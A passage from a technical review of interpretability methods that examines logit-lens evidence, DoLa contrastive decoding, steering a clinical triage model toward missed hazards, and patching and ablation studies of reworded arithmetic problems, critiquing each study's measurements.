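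In Mistral, accuracy falls from 61.6% with the lens at layer 17 to 45.2% at the final layer, which looks more like an override. But a lens that recovered no useful information at layer 17 would score about 50%, which is still better than the full model. Measuring accuracy on ordinary sentences at the same layer would help show how much information the lens recovers there.

### Contrasting late and early predictions

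DoLa, a method that Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on the late layers instead of bypassing them. It assumes that they add factual knowledge, but sometimes too little to put the correct answer first. To amplify what they add, DoLa compares each token's final probability $q_L$ with its probability $q_P$ in the lens at an earlier layer:

$$\text{score}(t) = \log q_L(t) - \log q_P(t).$$

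For each token it generates, the method picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, and it excludes tokens with low probability. The new logit difference between two remaining answers is their difference at the final layer minus their difference at the earlier layer.

DoLa therefore helps when late layers move towards the correct answer without reaching it. If the logit difference rises from −3 to −1, DoLa changes the final difference to +2. If late layers override a correct answer and the difference falls from +2 to −3, DoLa makes the error worse by changing the final difference to −5. If the early difference is zero, DoLa doesn't change the order of the answers.

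The original study reported results only for the first Llama models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with about 7 to 72 billion parameters and reported results with the best settings found for each. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of correct choices from 26% to 32% in the first Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. Five models showed no change, and three became less accurate, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%.

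On FACTOR, a test of factual text completion, Llama 7B gained 5 points and Pythia lost 3, while the other models changed by at most one point. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the original study had scored answers without turning the contrast into probabilities, an omission that can favour answers of a certain length. Correcting this lowered Llama 7B's result on one TruthfulQA measure from 0.64 to 0.52, still above the 0.41 it scored without DoLa.

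One proposed explanation is that DoLa fails because the correct and incorrect answers start to rise in probability at the same layer, so the earlier layers' predictions give it little to contrast with. That would explain why nothing changed in some models. But plots of probability can hide an early lead for one answer, so plotting the logit difference between the two would test the explanation more directly.

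### Correcting a clinical triage model

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether interpretability methods could get a model to catch medical hazards it had missed. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 patient cases, 144 of them with a hazard such as a drug interaction or an overdose. A program searched the model's replies for phrases such as "call 911". By this measure, the model caught 65 hazards and missed 79.

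A linear probe at layer 23 separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, so it would score a random hazard above a random harmless case 98.2% of the time. The researchers subtract the model's 45.1% detection rate from this figure and report a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action. But the two numbers measure different things, and a less strict search of the replies raises the detection rate to 72.9%.

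The probe may also have learned to recognise where a case came from. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. Calling every physician-written case a hazard would catch 92% of the hazards and correctly clear 73% of the harmless cases. Much of the probe's success may come from wording alone, because it already reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer.

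Using the logit lens, Basu and colleagues found no correct answer that later layers could have overwritten. They tracked six words, including "911" and "emergency", at the last position of the prompt. Even in the final layer, the words' average rank out of about 152,000 tokens was 13,380 for hazards the model caught and 16,370 for those it missed. A reply can warn of a hazard without starting with one of these words, so the ranks give little evidence of what the model had detected.

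The researchers still used the ranks to choose where to intervene, picking layer 22 because the difference between caught and missed hazards was clearest there. Their intervention adds a direction to the model's state, computed as the average state for caught hazards minus the average for missed ones and scaled to a chosen strength. They call this activation patching, although it doesn't replace a state with one from another run. A similar intervention at layer 23, where the probe worked best, included a random direction as a control.

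| Direction added | Strength | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Caught hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, chosen with the lens | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Layer 22, chosen with the lens | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Layer 23, chosen with the probe | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Layer 23, chosen with the probe | 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Layer 23, random | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Layer 23, random | 5 | 3 | 9 |

At strength 1, the chosen directions did no better than a random one. A few replies may have changed only because the original runs sampled tokens at random, while the altered runs always chose the most likely token.

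At higher strengths, the chosen directions corrected more misses than they caused. But the researchers computed the directions from the same 144 hazards they tested them on, and they report no results for the 256 harmless cases. If the directions make the model more likely to report a hazard whether or not there is one, they would correct missed hazards but also cause more false alarms.

In the experiments, adding one direction at one layer left at least three quarters of the misses uncorrected. This doesn't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that the model has nearly perfect knowledge that current methods can't turn into correct answers. The weak results aren't evidence against late overrides either, because the lens revealed none to repair.

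### Reworded arithmetic problems

Han, Rizk and Santosh (*Fragile Reasoning*, 2026) applied the lens, patching and ablation to the same set of wrong answers. They reworded 677 grade-school arithmetic problems without changing their meaning, for instance by replacing names or writing "60%" as "60 percent". The rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one on 28.8% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 45.1% for Mistral-7B.

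In the logit lens, the top predictions for the two wordings diverged earlier when the answer went wrong. In Llama-3, they diverged at layer 13.0 on average, compared with 14.7 when it didn't. The comparison doesn't track the correct answer, so it can't show whether that answer was ever ahead of the wrong one.

For 60 wrong answers per model, the researchers patched in states from the original wording at the tokens that differed, one layer at a time. They also set the output of one attention block or MLP to zero. In the table, an answer counts as recovered if the change worked at any layer. The last column gives the best result of separate attempts to repair all of a model's flipped answers.

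| Model | Recovered by patching | Recovered by removing one MLP | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues conclude that the failures are localised in Llama-3 but spread over many layers in Mistral and Qwen. However, the patching results for those two models are suspiciously low. Restoring the original states at every changed word after the first layer should nearly recreate the original run, however widely the later effects spread. It is more likely that the patched positions didn't match, because "60%" and "60 percent" can split into different numbers of tokens.

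Removing the MLPs one layer at a time gives each wrong answer about 30 chances to become right. These models change their answers when a character's name changes, so some removals will restore the correct answer by luck. If each removal had an independent 2% chance of doing so, 43% of wrong answers in a 28-layer model would count as recovered. Removing the same MLPs on problems that the model still answers correctly would show how often a removal makes a right answer wrong.

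In Llama-3, the repairs were much less successful than the patches. A patch gives each problem its own states from a run that reached the right answer, whereas the best repair added the same average difference between original and reworded states to every problem. The researchers also fine-tuned a few layers, which in Llama-3 were layers 3 to 5, far from the end. They counted how many flipped answers became right but not how many right answers became wrong. The difference between Llama-3's 12.2% and Qwen's 7.2% could be due to chance.

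### What a repair can show about location

A repair can work without undoing an override. Garcia improved counting by retraining the digit rows, without changing any layer. In Llama-3.1, restricting attention in the late layers corrected the model's answers on negated sentences, although the logit lens had shown the correct word ahead on barely half of them.

To support a claim about where the model overwrites correct answers, a repair should restore correct answers that ranked first before the altered layer but not in the full model's output. It should also use no activations from a correct run, and work better than an equally large change elsewhere. Halawi and colleagues came closest to this when they removed five attention heads, but they reported average accuracy, which doesn't show whether the recovered answers were the ones that had ranked first at earlier layers.

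A failed repair doesn't rule out the location either. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose one late head causes all 50 overrides and all 200 rescues. Removing it would lower accuracy by 15 points, even though the researcher had found the right head. Other heads could also compensate for its removal, leaving the 50 overridden answers wrong.

For this reason, the 50 overridden answers need to be counted separately. If the correct answers return when the head is removed but not when other heads are, the location is probably right, regardless of overall accuracy. If the answers stay wrong even when the head is removed and later components are held at their original outputs to rule out self-repair, then that head alone did not cause the override.
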